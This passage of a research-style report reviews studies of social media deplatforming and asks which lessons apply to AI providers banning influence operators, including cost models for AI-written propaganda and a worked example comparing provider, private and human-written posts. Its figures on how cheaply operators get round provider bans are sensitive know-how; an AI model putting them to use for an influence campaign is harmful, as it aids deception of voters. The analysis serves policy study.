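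Some evidence also suggests that the remaining accounts got worse in some ways. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* looked at communities that discussed vaccines. After January 8, the odds that a post came from the right-wing community around Trump's account were about a seventh of what earlier data predicted. The Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics adds in its summary of the study that posts from the targeted accounts and their political allies spread more widely after the removals, and that the quality of their information declined.

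A ban may also fail to break up an organized group's supporters. Twitter removed the Proud Boys, a far-right group with a record of street violence, in August 2018. In *Subdued but Unbroken*, Zhong and Zhang analyzed over 12 million tweets by about 9,000 of the group's supporters and found that the ban did little to weaken their cohesion, measured partly by how often they shared one another's posts and used the same links and hashtags.

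### Temporary bans and reinstated accounts

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found no significant difference in effect between the 55 temporary bans in their data and the 110 permanent ones, even though followers only have to wait out a temporary ban. They suggest that platforms consider temporary bans more often, and say that influencers who get their accounts back may behave better for fear of a harsher penalty.

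The evidence that temporary and permanent bans are equally effective is weak. On Google, attention after a temporary ban was an estimated 13 percent higher than after a permanent one, but the confidence interval runs from 46 percent lower to 135 percent higher. The study therefore cannot rule out that temporary bans are much less effective, or that they are more effective. It also did not separate week-long bans from month-long ones. The paper reverses the definitions of "temporary" and "permanent", apparently by mistake, but swapping the labels would not make the difference significant.

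There is even less evidence on what people do after they return. *I'll be back* (2021) compared tweets from restored Twitter accounts before their suspension and after their return, and found a similar emotional tone, including similar levels of disgust. This gives little support to the idea that suspension reforms how people write, though users could have become more careful about the rules without sounding friendlier.

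Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022 might have provided a much larger test. Banares (2022) reported in *Elon Musk promises to reinstate suspended accounts* that almost three-quarters of the votes in a November poll on Musk's account favored restoring suspended accounts, and that Musk promised to begin the following week. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' data ended in September 2022, so their results do not cover these returns.

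*Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) found that hate speech on Twitter rose dramatically after Musk bought the company. Most kinds of automated accounts also became more common, but "astroturf" bots, which fake grassroots support, became less common. Returning users can't explain all of these changes. The rise in hate speech began with the purchase, about a month before the promised amnesty for suspended accounts, and Musk had also fired many top executives and promised looser moderation. To isolate the effect of reinstatement, researchers would need to compare restored accounts with similar ones that stayed suspended.

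### Podcasts and other people's channels

Critics could fairly object that the studies would miss much of a banned influencer's remaining audience. Someone who listens to Alex Jones every day doesn't need to search for him on Google, read about him on Wikipedia or tweet about his show. Banned influencers can also appear on other people's podcasts, and fans can post clips of them from accounts that haven't been banned.

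There is evidence that banned material does come back this way. Buntain and Snegovaya cite research by Childs and colleagues on extreme creators whose material YouTube had removed. The creators kept their videos on BitChute, a site with looser rules, and ordinary Twitter users shared them from there. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* warns that counting posts and comments tends to underestimate activity on fringe platforms, the lightly moderated sites that take in banned users. Manoel Horta Ribeiro raised a similar concern about the *Nature* paper, telling Miller and Hendrix that more misinformation on other platforms might offset the decline on Twitter.

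The objection applies to Jhaver and colleagues, who measured only what happened on Twitter and acknowledge this limit, but it is weaker against the Google and Wikipedia results. When a banned influencer appears on a popular podcast, some listeners will hear the name for the first time and look it up. If guest appearances had fully replaced the lost exposure, searches should have recovered during the year after the ban, but they kept falling.

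Zhong and Zhang also cite reports that Yiannopoulos named the bans as a key factor in his bankruptcy, after he lost a book deal and campus appearances, and that Jones's viewership declined sharply. These are only two cases, and Yiannopoulos had an obvious reason to blame the platforms. Still, neither case suggests that other people's channels made up for the loss.

The objection changes what the 63 percent means. Suppose an influencer has 10,000 loyal daily listeners and 90,000 people who see an occasional clip by chance. Most of the searches probably come from the second group. If a ban removes nearly all of the occasional viewers but only a tenth of the loyal listeners, searches will collapse even though 9,000 people still listen every day. The influencer would have lost most of the audience they could sway in an election, but may have lost few potential donors or rally volunteers.

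Measuring visits directly would help separate these groups. *Deplatforming Donald Trump influences platform migration between Twitter and alternative sites* (Wei and Yang, 2025) used web-tracking data from 12,400 people in the United States, which can capture people who read or watch without posting. Audiences for guest appearances are harder to trace because their visits look like ordinary visits to someone else's channel. Researchers would have to know which episode each person played and who was on it.

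## Where banned users went and whether they became more extreme

The followers of a banned influencer each have to find the new channel themselves, but a banned community can move as a group. Its moderators can choose a site in advance, post the address and tell everyone when to go. Most of the evidence on such moves comes from Reddit, because it has closed many of its user-run forums, called subreddits, on known dates.

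### Two communities that built their own sites

r/The_Donald was a forum for supporters of Donald Trump. r/Incels was a forum for "involuntary celibates", men who believe their looks doom them to rejection by women. Reddit banned r/Incels on November 7, 2017. It stopped most members of r/The_Donald from posting on February 26, 2020, and closed the forum that June. Both communities moved to websites run by their own members, incels.co and thedonald.win. The moderators of r/The_Donald had set up their site the year before and advertised it at the top of the subreddit.

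In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2021) collected over 6 million posts from the 120 days before and after each move. They compared the trends before and after each move, leaving out the turbulent 15 days on either side. The table shows the values of the two trend lines on the day of the move.

| Daily figure at the time of the move | r/The_Donald to thedonald.win | r/Incels to incels.co |
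|---|---|---|
| Posts | 26,650 to 12,234 (−54%) | 4,840 to 2,189 (−55%) |
| People posting | 7,593 to 2,819 (−63%) | 960 to 183 (−81%) |
| People posting for the first time | 215 to 137 (−36%) | 225 to 10 (−96%) |

The paper divides each drop by the forum's average over the preceding 120 days instead. This gives 55, 65 and 30 percent for r/The_Donald, and two drops of more than 100 percent for r/Incels, which had been growing quickly.

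The table probably overstates how much activity disappeared, because it follows each community to only one destination. After the ban on r/Incels, an older subreddit called r/Braincels reportedly became popular with the same users. The figures also leave out people who read without posting. Still, both communities lost more than half of their daily posts, even though their leaders organized the move.

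### How researchers measure extremity

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also looked for signs that the members had become more radical. To list each community's "objects of fixation", they used a program to find the 250 words most overused in the subreddit compared with Reddit as a whole, and three of the researchers chose the relevant ones by hand, such as "leftist" for r/The_Donald and "feminism" for r/Incels. They then used Google's Perspective software to score the posts containing these words, and counted a post as toxic if it scored above 0.8 out of 1. They also used software to count angry words, swear words and pronouns. Frequent use of "we" can indicate a strong group identity, and earlier research had linked frequent use of "they" to extremism.

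On thedonald.win, the share of these posts that were toxic jumped by 0.9 percentage points, or 42 percent of its earlier average, and then declined slowly. Use of "we" rose by a third, while use of "they" dropped at first and then climbed. None of these three measures changed significantly for the Incels community as a whole.

The total number of toxic posts may have fallen even in the Trump community. If the 42 percent increase applied to all posts, a site with 55 percent fewer posts would have had about 36 percent fewer toxic ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on who reads the remaining posts and what they do afterwards. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the link between such signals and real-world harm is unclear.

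The signals measure wording, which is a poor guide to belief. A Trump supporter who writes "we will win in November" raises the count of "we" without becoming more radical. A calm post giving a politician's home address could score close to zero for toxicity and be far more dangerous than a string of insults. People may also express views on a new site that they already held but kept to themselves on Reddit, which might have removed such posts.

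### From Reddit to Voat

Voat, a copy of Reddit with very little moderation, took in a series of banned communities before it shut down in December 2020. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (Monti, Cinelli and colleagues, 2023) compares two of them. Reddit banned r/FatPeopleHate, which mocked overweight people, in June 2015, and r/GreatAwakening, which was devoted to the QAnon conspiracy theory, in September 2018. The table shows roughly what their members did in the six months after each ban.

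| Response to the ban | r/FatPeopleHate (70,739 users) | r/GreatAwakening (24,569 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on Reddit only | 65% | 30% |
| Used both Reddit and Voat | 15% | 29% |
| Left Reddit for Voat | 4% | 20% |
| Left Reddit and did not join Voat | 16% | 22% |

To make these estimates, Monti and colleagues assumed that the unusual number of new accounts in the matching Voat communities came from Reddit, and that people who kept their username were typical of everyone who moved. Some of the new accounts may have belonged to people who had never posted in the subreddit, which would make the figures for Voat too high. But the gap between the two communities is wide, and it persisted when the researchers changed the cutoffs.

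Most people who moved posted less on Voat than they had on Reddit, including those in the conspiracy community. The main exception was a small group of QAnon enthusiasts. Among those who left Reddit completely, the most active 1 percent posted more than before. QAnon followers also rebuilt some of their relationships. Of the pairs of QAnon users who had commented on the same Reddit posts, 16.7 percent met again on Voat, more than would be expected by chance. For r/FatPeopleHate the figure was 9.4 percent, about the level expected by chance.

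Counting activity only on the new site can make a move look more successful than it was. Ahmed (2026), in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, counted posts and comments in the matching Voat communities for 90 days before and after each ban. The total rose from 180 to 46,750 for FatPeopleHate and from 3,727 to 36,051 for GreatAwakening. The GreatAwakening total grew almost tenfold, but only to about 400 posts and comments a day. On Reddit, r/GreatAwakening had averaged 10,000 comments a day, according to Monti and colleagues. These counts are only roughly comparable because they come from different datasets, but Voat seems to have replaced a small part of the activity that Reddit removed.

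Ahmed also shows why posts about moving are weak evidence that people moved. When a person checked the posts that a keyword search had flagged as being about migration, only about a fifth of them were. In the FatPeopleHate community on Voat, the share of posts that were really about moving fell from 3.8 to 0.6 percent as activity rose sharply, because the new arrivals mostly talked about other things.

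Voat also had forums for jokes, games and technology, whose users had nothing to do with the bans. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues, 2025) followed six of these forums through four waves of Reddit bans from 2015 to 2020. The forums' average toxicity score rose from about 0.12 in late 2015 to about 0.25 in mid-2018, then leveled off. On r/funny, the Reddit counterpart of the largest forum, toxicity stayed flat.

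The newcomers changed these forums because there were so many of them. In a typical month, only about 3 percent had as many connections as the best-connected tenth of existing users. Until 2018, newcomers mostly replied to one another. They mixed more with existing users after the QAnon ban in September 2018, but by then many of the existing users had arrived after earlier bans, and hostile talk was normal.

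Tomašević and colleagues could not tell where the newcomers came from, and Voat's loose rules would have attracted hostile people even if Reddit had banned nobody. Toxicity also rose gradually, with no sudden change at any one ban. The technology forum barely differed from its Reddit counterpart over the whole period. The study therefore makes it plausible that Reddit's bans made other people's forums worse, but doesn't prove it.

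### When a whole site loses its host

Parler, a social network popular with Trump supporters and conspiracy theorists, went offline on January 11, 2021, when Amazon stopped hosting it after the attack on the US Capitol. It returned on another hosting service on February 25. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media* used data from tracking software on the computers and phones of 112,705 Americans, who were paid to take part. The data ran from August 2020 to June 2021 and included people who read without posting.

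The main comparison covered 996 people. The treated group had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020, and the control group was made up of similar people who used other fringe platforms. During the shutdown, a Parler user's chance of visiting another fringe platform on a given day rose by 10.9 percentage points on computers and 15.9 points on phones, relative to the control group. This roughly offset the lost visits to Parler, and Parler users' total use of fringe platforms did not change significantly.

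Twitter's mass suspension came three days before Parler went offline, and Parler users may have been more likely than others to lose their Twitter accounts. Some of their extra visits to fringe platforms could therefore have been a response to Twitter's bans, though this is less likely because their use of mainstream sites didn't change significantly. The study recorded only whether a person visited on a given day, not how long they stayed or what they saw.

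A TRAILS article summarizes research by Cody Buntain and colleagues on the deplatforming that followed the January 6 riot. Users who expected to lose their accounts had told others where the discussion would continue. Gab was one of the platforms that gained. Interest in it grew on Twitter, on Reddit and in Google searches, and hate speech on Gab rose far above its level in previous months.

Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members organize harassment campaigns, survived a much longer effort to shut it down. In August 2022, a Canadian transgender activist whom its members had targeted began campaigning on Twitter for technology companies to drop the forum. Cloudflare, which protected the forum from attacks meant to overload it, withdrew on September 3. A Russian competitor took over but quit two days later, and several of the largest internet carriers later blocked traffic to the site. The forum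 was completely offline for about a week in September and another in October.

*No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) tracked the forum Kiwi Farms from July to December 2022. When Cloudflare withdrew its services, visits doubled for a day because people were curious. Members talked on Telegram while the forum was down and returned when it came back. They did not move in significant numbers to its main rival, Lolcow Farm. By the end of the year, posts, active users and traffic had all fallen to about half their earlier levels.

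About half of the core members were still posting after the disruption, but only 13 percent of the casual members were. The 13 percent figure probably exaggerates the effect, because the comparison seems to include everyone who had posted since the forum opened in 2013, and many casual members may have stopped posting long before Cloudflare acted.

The halving did not last either. Vu and colleagues report that Kiwi Farms later returned to its earlier level of activity. The owner had backups of everything, founded a hosting company and built his own protection against attacks. Meanwhile, his opponents lost interest, and tweets supporting the campaign fell from nearly 900 a day at the peak to almost none within about a month. But by mid-2023 the forum was running mainly on the dark web, which takes special software to reach, and its ordinary website was unstable.

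### Banned individuals on Gettr

Gettr, a copy of Twitter that opened in July 2021, attracted many people whom Twitter had banned. In *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media*, Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli (2023) followed Gettr until May 2022 and compared 454 verified users who were banned from Twitter with 1,588 who still had Twitter accounts. On an average day, 53 percent of the banned users were active on Gettr, against 10 percent of the others. The banned users also kept using the site for longer.

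When the podcaster Joe Rogan joined Gettr in January 2022, many of his fans followed. He left ten days later, and many other users went too. Banned users who had joined the previous July did not leave any faster than before, presumably because they could not go back to Twitter.

Mekacher and colleagues had no access to the banned users' old tweets, so they could not compare these users' activity before and after the bans. The best available comparison is with users who still had both accounts, 69 percent of whom were active on Twitter on an average day. If the banned users had once been similarly active on Twitter, they had become somewhat less active. The banned users were mostly public figures with verified accounts, and their fans may have behaved differently.

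A quiet site can also become active quickly. In the days before rioters stormed government buildings in Brasília in January 2023, interactions among users in Gettr's Portuguese-language network became much denser, and a few accounts dominated the conversation. Many users discussed claims that the election had been rigged. The timing suggests that Gettr helped mobilize people, though the network data cannot show how many rioters used it.

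### Those who stayed on Reddit

On June 29, 2020, Reddit banned about 2,000 subreddits. In *The Great Ban*, Cima, Trujillo and colleagues (2024) examined 16,828 regular users of the 15 most popular ones, using 16 million comments from the seven months before and after the ban. To compare the two periods, they looked at what these users wrote elsewhere on Reddit.

Of these users, 15.6 percent never commented on Reddit again during the seven months. Before the ban, those who left had been more toxic than those who stayed, with a median score of 0.153 against 0.137. A similar share left after Reddit's bans in 2015. *Reddit Rehab* (2025), a study of how users reacted when Reddit's changes shut down popular mobile apps, cites research that found about 20 percent of profiles inactive after those bans.

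Users who stayed on Reddit became slightly less toxic, by 6.6 percent on average. But the toxicity scores of about 5 percent of users rose by more than 0.1, which is over 70 percent of the typical score before the ban. Cima and colleagues call these users resentful. In most of the subreddits, large increases were much more common than large decreases.

Part of that imbalance comes from the limits of the scale. Scores run from 0 to 1, so someone who starts at 0.137 can rise by 0.863 but fall by only 0.137. If scores vary at random between periods, the biggest changes will mostly be increases. The study also had no control group, and the second half of 2020 included a presidential election that might have made anyone angrier. The 5 percent is therefore an upper limit on the share of users whom the ban itself made much more toxic.

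Some people may also have taken a ban as a chance to leave a movement. In *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?*, Russo, Styzcen and colleagues (2025) studied r/exredpill, a subreddit that supports men who want to leave antifeminist communities. Activity on r/exredpill was 88 percent higher than the researchers' model predicted after Reddit banned r/Braincels in 2019, and 65 percent higher after it banned r/MGTOW, a forum for men who shun women, in 2021. The researchers based their predictions partly on 48 subreddits with similar users that Reddit had left alone. The milder step of quarantining a forum, which hides it from search and shows visitors a warning, had no clear effect.

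These are large increases from a small base. r/exredpill had about 12,700 users in the data and r/MGTOW about 122,500, so most members of the banned forums never posted on r/exredpill. Joining a support group is also only a first step. But research that covers only fringe platforms would miss these people.

### Did people change, or did the most extreme ones move?

A community can become more extreme after a ban without anyone in it changing. Suppose a forum has 90 casual members, who write 5 toxic posts in every 100, and 10 committed members, who write 30. If everyone posts equally often, 7.5 percent of all posts are toxic. If only the committed members move to a new site and keep writing as they did before, 30 percent of the posts there will be toxic. To distinguish this selection effect from a change in individuals, researchers have to compare the same people before and after the move.

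Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared posting before and after the move for 8,651 members of the Trump community and 286 members of the Incels community who had kept their usernames. People on both new sites posted more on average than members had on Reddit, but the results suggest this was because more active members were more likely to move. On Reddit, the Trump supporters in this matched group had written 127 posts each in 120 days, compared with 37 for all members of their community. For the Incels, the figures were 320 and 20. After the move, a typical matched user posted 43 percent less in the Trump community and 31 percent less in the Incels community.

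The toxicity results suggest that individuals changed what they wrote. Among the Trump supporters who kept their usernames, the share of toxic posts rose by about a third. Toxicity did not rise significantly among the Incels, but their use of hostile words rose by 10 percent, an increase that did not appear in the figures for the whole community. The toxicity comparison covers only people who wrote at least one toxic post on each site, so it leaves out anyone who started or stopped writing such posts after the move.

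Monti and colleagues also followed people by username. The share of toxic comments rose from 28 to 36 percent among QAnon followers and from 25 to 35 percent among members of r/FatPeopleHate. If being driven off Reddit had radicalized people, those who left it completely should have changed the most. That was true of the QAnon group, but in the FatPeopleHate group, toxicity rose by 10.5 percentage points among those who still used Reddit and by 5.2 points among those who had left. Those who still used Reddit may have used Voat to say what Reddit would not allow.

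Mekacher and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the same person can write differently on different platforms. Users with accounts on both Twitter and Gettr were more toxic on Twitter during the same months, with median toxicity scores of 0.09 on Twitter and 0.04 on Gettr. They had hardly anyone to argue with on Gettr, but on Twitter they could argue with Democrats and journalists, and their tweets were more toxic when they mentioned other accounts. A change in toxicity after a move can therefore come from the other people on the platform or its rules, even if the person's views stay the same.

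At Kiwi Farms, the toxicity of long-standing members rose by 30 to 50 percent shortly after the Twitter campaign began and returned to normal within days. People who joined after Cloudflare withdrew were two to two and a half times as toxic as usual for the first two weeks, after which their toxicity also fell. Most of the temporary rise after the withdrawal therefore came from new members.

The other studies cannot settle the question. Cima and colleagues found that the people who left Reddit had already been more toxic than those who stayed, but did not follow them elsewhere. The Parler study tracked individuals but not what they wrote. Neither Ahmed nor Tomašević and colleagues could link Voat accounts to Reddit accounts. None of the studies included a survey of people's beliefs before and after a ban, so the evidence of change is about how they wrote, and there is no direct evidence that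 bans made their views more extreme.

### When people move

The effects of a ban differ most clearly by whether it removes a person, a community or a whole platform. A banned individual loses much of the public's attention. A banned community can take its most active members along, but in the best-measured cases it lost more than half of its daily posts. When Parler shut down, its users replaced almost all of their lost activity on other sites. They were already on a fringe platform, so the shutdown could not cut them off from the mainstream, and similar sites were easy to reach.

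Moving is also easier when an alternative is ready. The site thedonald.win had been ready for months, and Voat already had several QAnon communities when Reddit banned r/GreatAwakening. When Reddit banned r/FatPeopleHate in 2015, Voat was tiny, and the influx crashed its servers. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that platforms should ban such communities early, before they have enough members to fill a site of their own. But Voat's history suggests that if the only alternative is small and has no separate place for the newcomers, they may overwhelm its ordinary forums.

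Commitment matters too, as the core members of Kiwi Farms and the QAnon followers on Voat showed. The evidence from the 2020 Reddit ban is more mixed. About 31 percent of the regular users of r/DebateAltRight, a far-right political forum, left Reddit, compared with 14 percent of those at r/DarkHumorAndMemes. But only 10 percent of regular users left from r/ChapoTrapHouse, a left-wing political forum. People with strong political views may stay on a site if they can still find much of what they want there.

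## Which lessons from social media bans apply to AI models

Influencers lost much of their public attention when social media platforms banned them. Banned communities rebuilt part of their activity elsewhere, and some of their members wrote more aggressively after the move. These effects all depend on how followers and fellow members react. An operator using a chatbot has no followers or fellow members there, so the results may not hold for AI models.

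### The operator keeps the audience

When Twitter banned Alex Jones, it separated him from his followers there. An AI provider can't do this to an operator, because the operator's readers are on other companies' platforms. The Russian network Rybar has about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, according to OpenAI, and closing ChatGPT accounts linked to the network could not remove any of them. OpenAI banned the promoters of the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank, in August 2026, but the institute's website was still live and getting new content when the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* described the case.

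The campaign against Sanae Takaichi faced restrictions from both ChatGPT and social media platforms. It went ahead without ChatGPT's help, but the platforms took down almost 200 of its accounts within days, by the ChatGPT user's own count. The posts OpenAI's investigators could still find had hardly any views. The takedowns may have contributed, but many of the accounts were new and might have drawn little attention anyway.

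Losing a tool can shrink an operator's audience indirectly if the operator then publishes less or worse material. The effect depends on how much of the material came from the tool. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian operation, Dark Clark, that ran a fake research center in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the center published appeared to be original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians. Those employees could continue their research without ChatGPT.

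Exposure may do more damage than the ban itself. *Le Monde* covered OpenAI's findings about the Burke Institute, and the institute responded with a heated statement. Its website had claimed UNICEF as a partner, but the institute did not address UNICEF's denial in the statement. Such publicity can drive away a front organization's readers and contributors. It comes from publishing the findings, which a provider can do whether or not it closes the accounts.

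Banning a user from an AI model is more like a social media ban when the model itself talks to the public. In a Cambodian romance scam that OpenAI disrupted, advertisements led Indonesian men to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. If a political campaign used a similar chatbot to deceive voters, a ban would interrupt the conversations, but the operator would keep the advertisements and could connect them to another model.

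### Nobody else has to move

Even communities that planned their moves, such as r/The_Donald, lost much of their activity. People visit a forum because other people are there, so each member who stays behind makes the new site less attractive to the rest. A language model is useful even without other users. An operator who switches models can keep posting from the same accounts, and readers have no way of noticing the change.

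Switching still takes some work. The operator has to adapt instructions to the new model, check its output in the target language and perhaps reconnect software. In an organization, a manager can order the staff to do this, whereas the moderators of a subreddit could only invite people to follow them. Some operators already use several models, so they will have done this work before any ban.

Social media bans suggest that people move more easily when an alternative is ready, and that committed people move more often than casual ones. Both lessons apply to AI models. An operator with a contract to fulfill has a strong reason to move, and other models are available immediately. Casual users may react more like the members of r/FatPeopleHate, most of whom stayed on Reddit and did not join Voat. Someone who mainly uses ChatGPT for homework and once asks it for a fake quotation from a senator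 may accept the refusal rather than try another model.

### Radicalization without a community

The studies of radicalization followed people who had joined a group and talked to its other members. Paid operators, however, write what a client or superior wants. A restriction could make their posts more hostile or extreme without changing their opinions, because they may switch to a model that writes things the old one refused to. They may also have new orders.

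The lessons from social media bans apply more closely to ordinary users. A voter who grows tired of ChatGPT's refusals might switch to a chatbot built for supporters of one party. The new chatbot might agree with everything the voter writes, including hostile remarks about the other side. But it would lack some of what a forum offers, such as other members to impress and a reputation to defend.

There is little direct evidence on such users. The closest experiment, *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), began in September 2025 with a survey of American Democrats and Republicans. Participants later talked to a chatbot that took a partisan side and argued for or against their opinion on an issue. Polarization fell when the chatbot defied expectations by disagreeing with people on its own side or agreeing with people on the other.

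A chatbot that people seek out for its politics would probably confirm their expectations instead. The result gives some reason to think such a chatbot wouldn't reduce polarization in the same way, but it doesn't show that the chatbot would increase polarization.

*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) also found that a chatbot can ease hostility. The researchers gave 1,069 Democrats and Republicans a five-minute conversation with one of two chatbots, which used the same model and were equally polite but discussed different topics. Afterwards, participants had to choose between spending three minutes talking to a real supporter of the other party and spending them reflecting on death. They then had to do what they chose, which makes the choice more informative than a survey answer.

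In both experiments, the researchers assigned people a chatbot, so neither tested people who had chosen a partisan one, let alone people who had done so because another provider refused them. To find out whether refusals radicalize users, researchers would need to follow the same people before and after they switched, as Monti and colleagues did with usernames on Reddit and Voat.

### Musser's model of a propagandist's costs

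An operator can switch to another model without losing their audience, so a restriction may mainly affect the operator's costs. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated these costs for a propagandist who needs large numbers of short social media posts. The propagandist can pay people to write the posts, use a provider's monitored model, or run an open-weight model privately. When a model writes the posts, a person reads each one and discards the unusable ones.

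Musser drew 10,000 random combinations of values from the ranges below.

| Assumption | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 | Job advertisements and press reports on Russian operations |
| Posts a worker writes per hour | 5 to 25 | Press reports on Russian operations |
| Speed of generating and reviewing a post, compared with writing one | 2 to 10 times as fast | Studies of programmers using AI |
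| Cost of running the model, per post | $0.0006 to $0.024 | Providers' prices in 2023, with a margin for private equipment |
| Cost of getting around a ban | 0.5 to 2 hours of a worker's time | Musser's guess, which he calls perhaps generous |

On these assumptions, a post written by hand costs an average of $0.44. For posts written by a model, the formula is:

Cost per usable post = (cost of generating one post + cost of reviewing one post) / share of posts that are usable

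Musser found that, on average, a model becomes worthwhile once 25 percent of its posts are usable. Across the random draws, the 95 percent range for this threshold runs from 12 to 51 percent. At 25 percent, a worker has to review four posts to get a usable one, so the model saves money if reviewing four posts takes less time than writing one.

A more reliable model saves much more. If 75 percent of its posts are usable, a campaign of 10 million posts saves an average of $3 million, about two-thirds of the cost of human writers. The estimate ranges from $430,000 to $9.4 million because little is known about wages and productivity in influence operations.

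Musser then added monitoring, so each post carries some chance that the provider notices the misuse and closes the account. After that, a worker has to spend time getting around the ban. If the propagandist's only alternative is to pay human writers, a detection chance below about 0.1 percent per post makes little difference. The chance has to reach about 4 percent (range 0.9 to 12 percent) before the propagandist gives up on a model that is 75 percent reliable.

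An open-weight model changes this result because the propagandist can switch to it once bans make the provider's model more expensive. Musser considered a case in which the open-weight model was 90 percent as reliable as the provider's and both produced usable posts more than half the time. In that case, detecting about 0.2 percent of posts would make the propagandist switch, and better detection would add no further cost. Across 10 million posts, monitoring would always cost the propagandist less than $250,000. Without the open-weight model, it could cost between just under $1 million and about $3.5 million, depending on how reliable the provider's model was.

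Musser also gives a figure of $740,000 when comparing a provider's model that is 75 percent reliable with an open-weight model that is 70 percent reliable. This appears to be a mistake, because the paper's formula gives about $96,000 when averaged over the ranges in the table.

These figures exclude the cost of setting up a private model. Musser estimated that adapting one for $600 would pay off for campaigns of more than roughly 130,000 posts, if the provider's model was equally good and the provider detected 0.1 percent of posts. Smaller campaigns would spend less by staying with the provider, despite the bans. Training a model from scratch for $4.6 million would pay off only beyond about 410 million posts.

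The model has important gaps. Its wage figures come almost entirely from Russian operations, and its figures for reviewing speed come from programming, a very different job. It covers only the cost of writing, but maintaining a network of fake accounts often costs more than filling it with posts, so even a large percentage change in writing costs may have little effect on an operation's total budget. It also leaves out improvements in quality, such as the removal of language mistakes that reveal an operator is foreign.

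Musser also doubts that propagandists always look for the cheapest method. Analysts expected a wave of Russian deepfakes in the 2010s, but fake videos remained a minor part of Russian operations long after the technology existed. In April 2023, when open-weight models were already available, a researcher found Twitter accounts posting ChatGPT's standard refusal message, apparently because someone had tried to automate posts with ChatGPT and hadn't checked the results. Someone that careless might give up after a refusal, even if switching to an open-weight model would save money. Restrictions could therefore deter more people than the cost model predicts.

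### A worked example

The invented figures below show who would lose most from a restriction. A provider's model costs $0.01 per post to run, a private model costs $0.005, and having a person review a post costs $0.20. 80 percent of posts from the provider's model are usable, compared with 60 percent from the private model. Human writers charge $1 per post.

- Provider's model: ($0.01 + $0.20) / 0.8 = about $0.26 per usable post
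- Private model: ($0.005 + $0.20) / 0.6 = about $0.34 per usable post, plus $2,000 to set up

Producing 100,000 usable posts costs $26,250 with the provider's model, about $36,170 with the private model and $100,000 with human writers. If the provider shuts the operator out completely, switching to the private model raises the operator's cost by 38 percent. But the operator still saves about $63,800 compared with human writers, or 87 percent of what it saved with the provider's model.

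The table shows how this changes with the size of the campaign.

| Usable posts | Provider's model | Private model | Human writers | Rise in cost if the provider shuts the operator out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $260 | $2,340 | $1,000 | 281% (human writers are cheapest) |
| 10,000 | $2,625 | $5,420 | $10,000 | 106% |
| 100,000 | $26,250 | $36,170 | $100,000 | 38% |
| 1,000,000 | $262,500 | $343,670 | $1,000,000 | 31% |

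An operator who loses access to the provider's model and needs fewer than about 3,000 posts would spend less on human writers than on a private model. A volunteer who can't pay writers would have to write the posts alone. At 15 posts an hour, the middle of Musser's range, 1,000 posts would take 67 hours. Many volunteers would probably write far fewer posts or give up.

The effect of a restriction also depends on the operator's technical skill. If an operator has to pay a specialist $20,000 to set up the private model, the model becomes cheaper than human writers only above about 30,000 posts. For a beginner who gets usable posts from it less than about a fifth of the time, human writers would be cheaper at any volume. An operator who already has a private model running pays no setup cost, so the restriction raises the cost by 30 percent whatever the size of the campaign.

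A setup cost of $2,000 is plausible, though it could easily be higher or lower. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) simulated the computing power needed for several harmful campaigns, including one modeled on disinformation about Brexit. Ten older data-center chips, which Puri says cost "mere thousands of dollars" on eBay, would be more than enough for any of them. The simulation assumed models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and Puri concedes it is not completely proven that models of this size are good enough.

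A restriction has a smaller effect if it doesn't shut operators out. In the example, an operator who needs 100,000 usable posts has to generate 125,000 with the provider's model. If each ban costs the operator $7, close to Musser's average, one ban per 1,000 posts adds only $875. The provider would have to ban the operator about once every 88 posts before the private model became cheaper. The operator would then switch to it, so enforcement could not add more than about $9,900 to the operator's costs.

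That sum would be less than 2 percent of the $600,000 a year that the Rybar-linked user's most ambitious project might have cost. The restriction works best against people with small campaigns, little money and few technical skills. Deterring them still reduces total misuse, because 100 volunteers who each give up on 1,000 posts lower the total by as much as one firm that gives up on 100,000.

### When software reviews the posts

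Most of the cost in both Musser's model and the invented example comes from paying the person who reviews the posts. Since 2023, language models have become able to do some of this reviewing. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) had four small models write replies to 180 Reddit discussions in the voices of eight political characters, such as an aggressive and sarcastic right-wing extremist. Another copy of one of the models then graded all 11,520 replies, with no human raters involved. Everything ran on ordinary computer equipment.

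The grading model generally rated the replies as a good fit for their characters, with typical scores of 4.1 to 4.3 out of 5. It is unclear whether people would give similar scores. The grading model did not appear to favor its own writing, since it gave its own replies the lowest average scores for fit in most of the comparisons. The replies were also often the wrong length. When the models answered an original Reddit post, only 3 to 25 percent of their replies, depending on the model, were within 20 percent of the 300-character target. A propagandist who needed exact lengths would have to discard most of them, but a simple program could do this at almost no cost.

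If software in the example reviews each post for $0.01 and accepts the same share of posts as a person would, the provider's model costs ($0.01 + $0.01) / 0.8, or $0.025 per usable post. The private model costs ($0.005 + $0.01) / 0.6, also $0.025. It still produces more bad posts, but reviewing is now cheap enough that its lower running cost offsets the expense of discarding them. For 100,000 posts, the provider's model costs $2,500 and the private model $4,500 including setup, compared with $100,000 for human writers.

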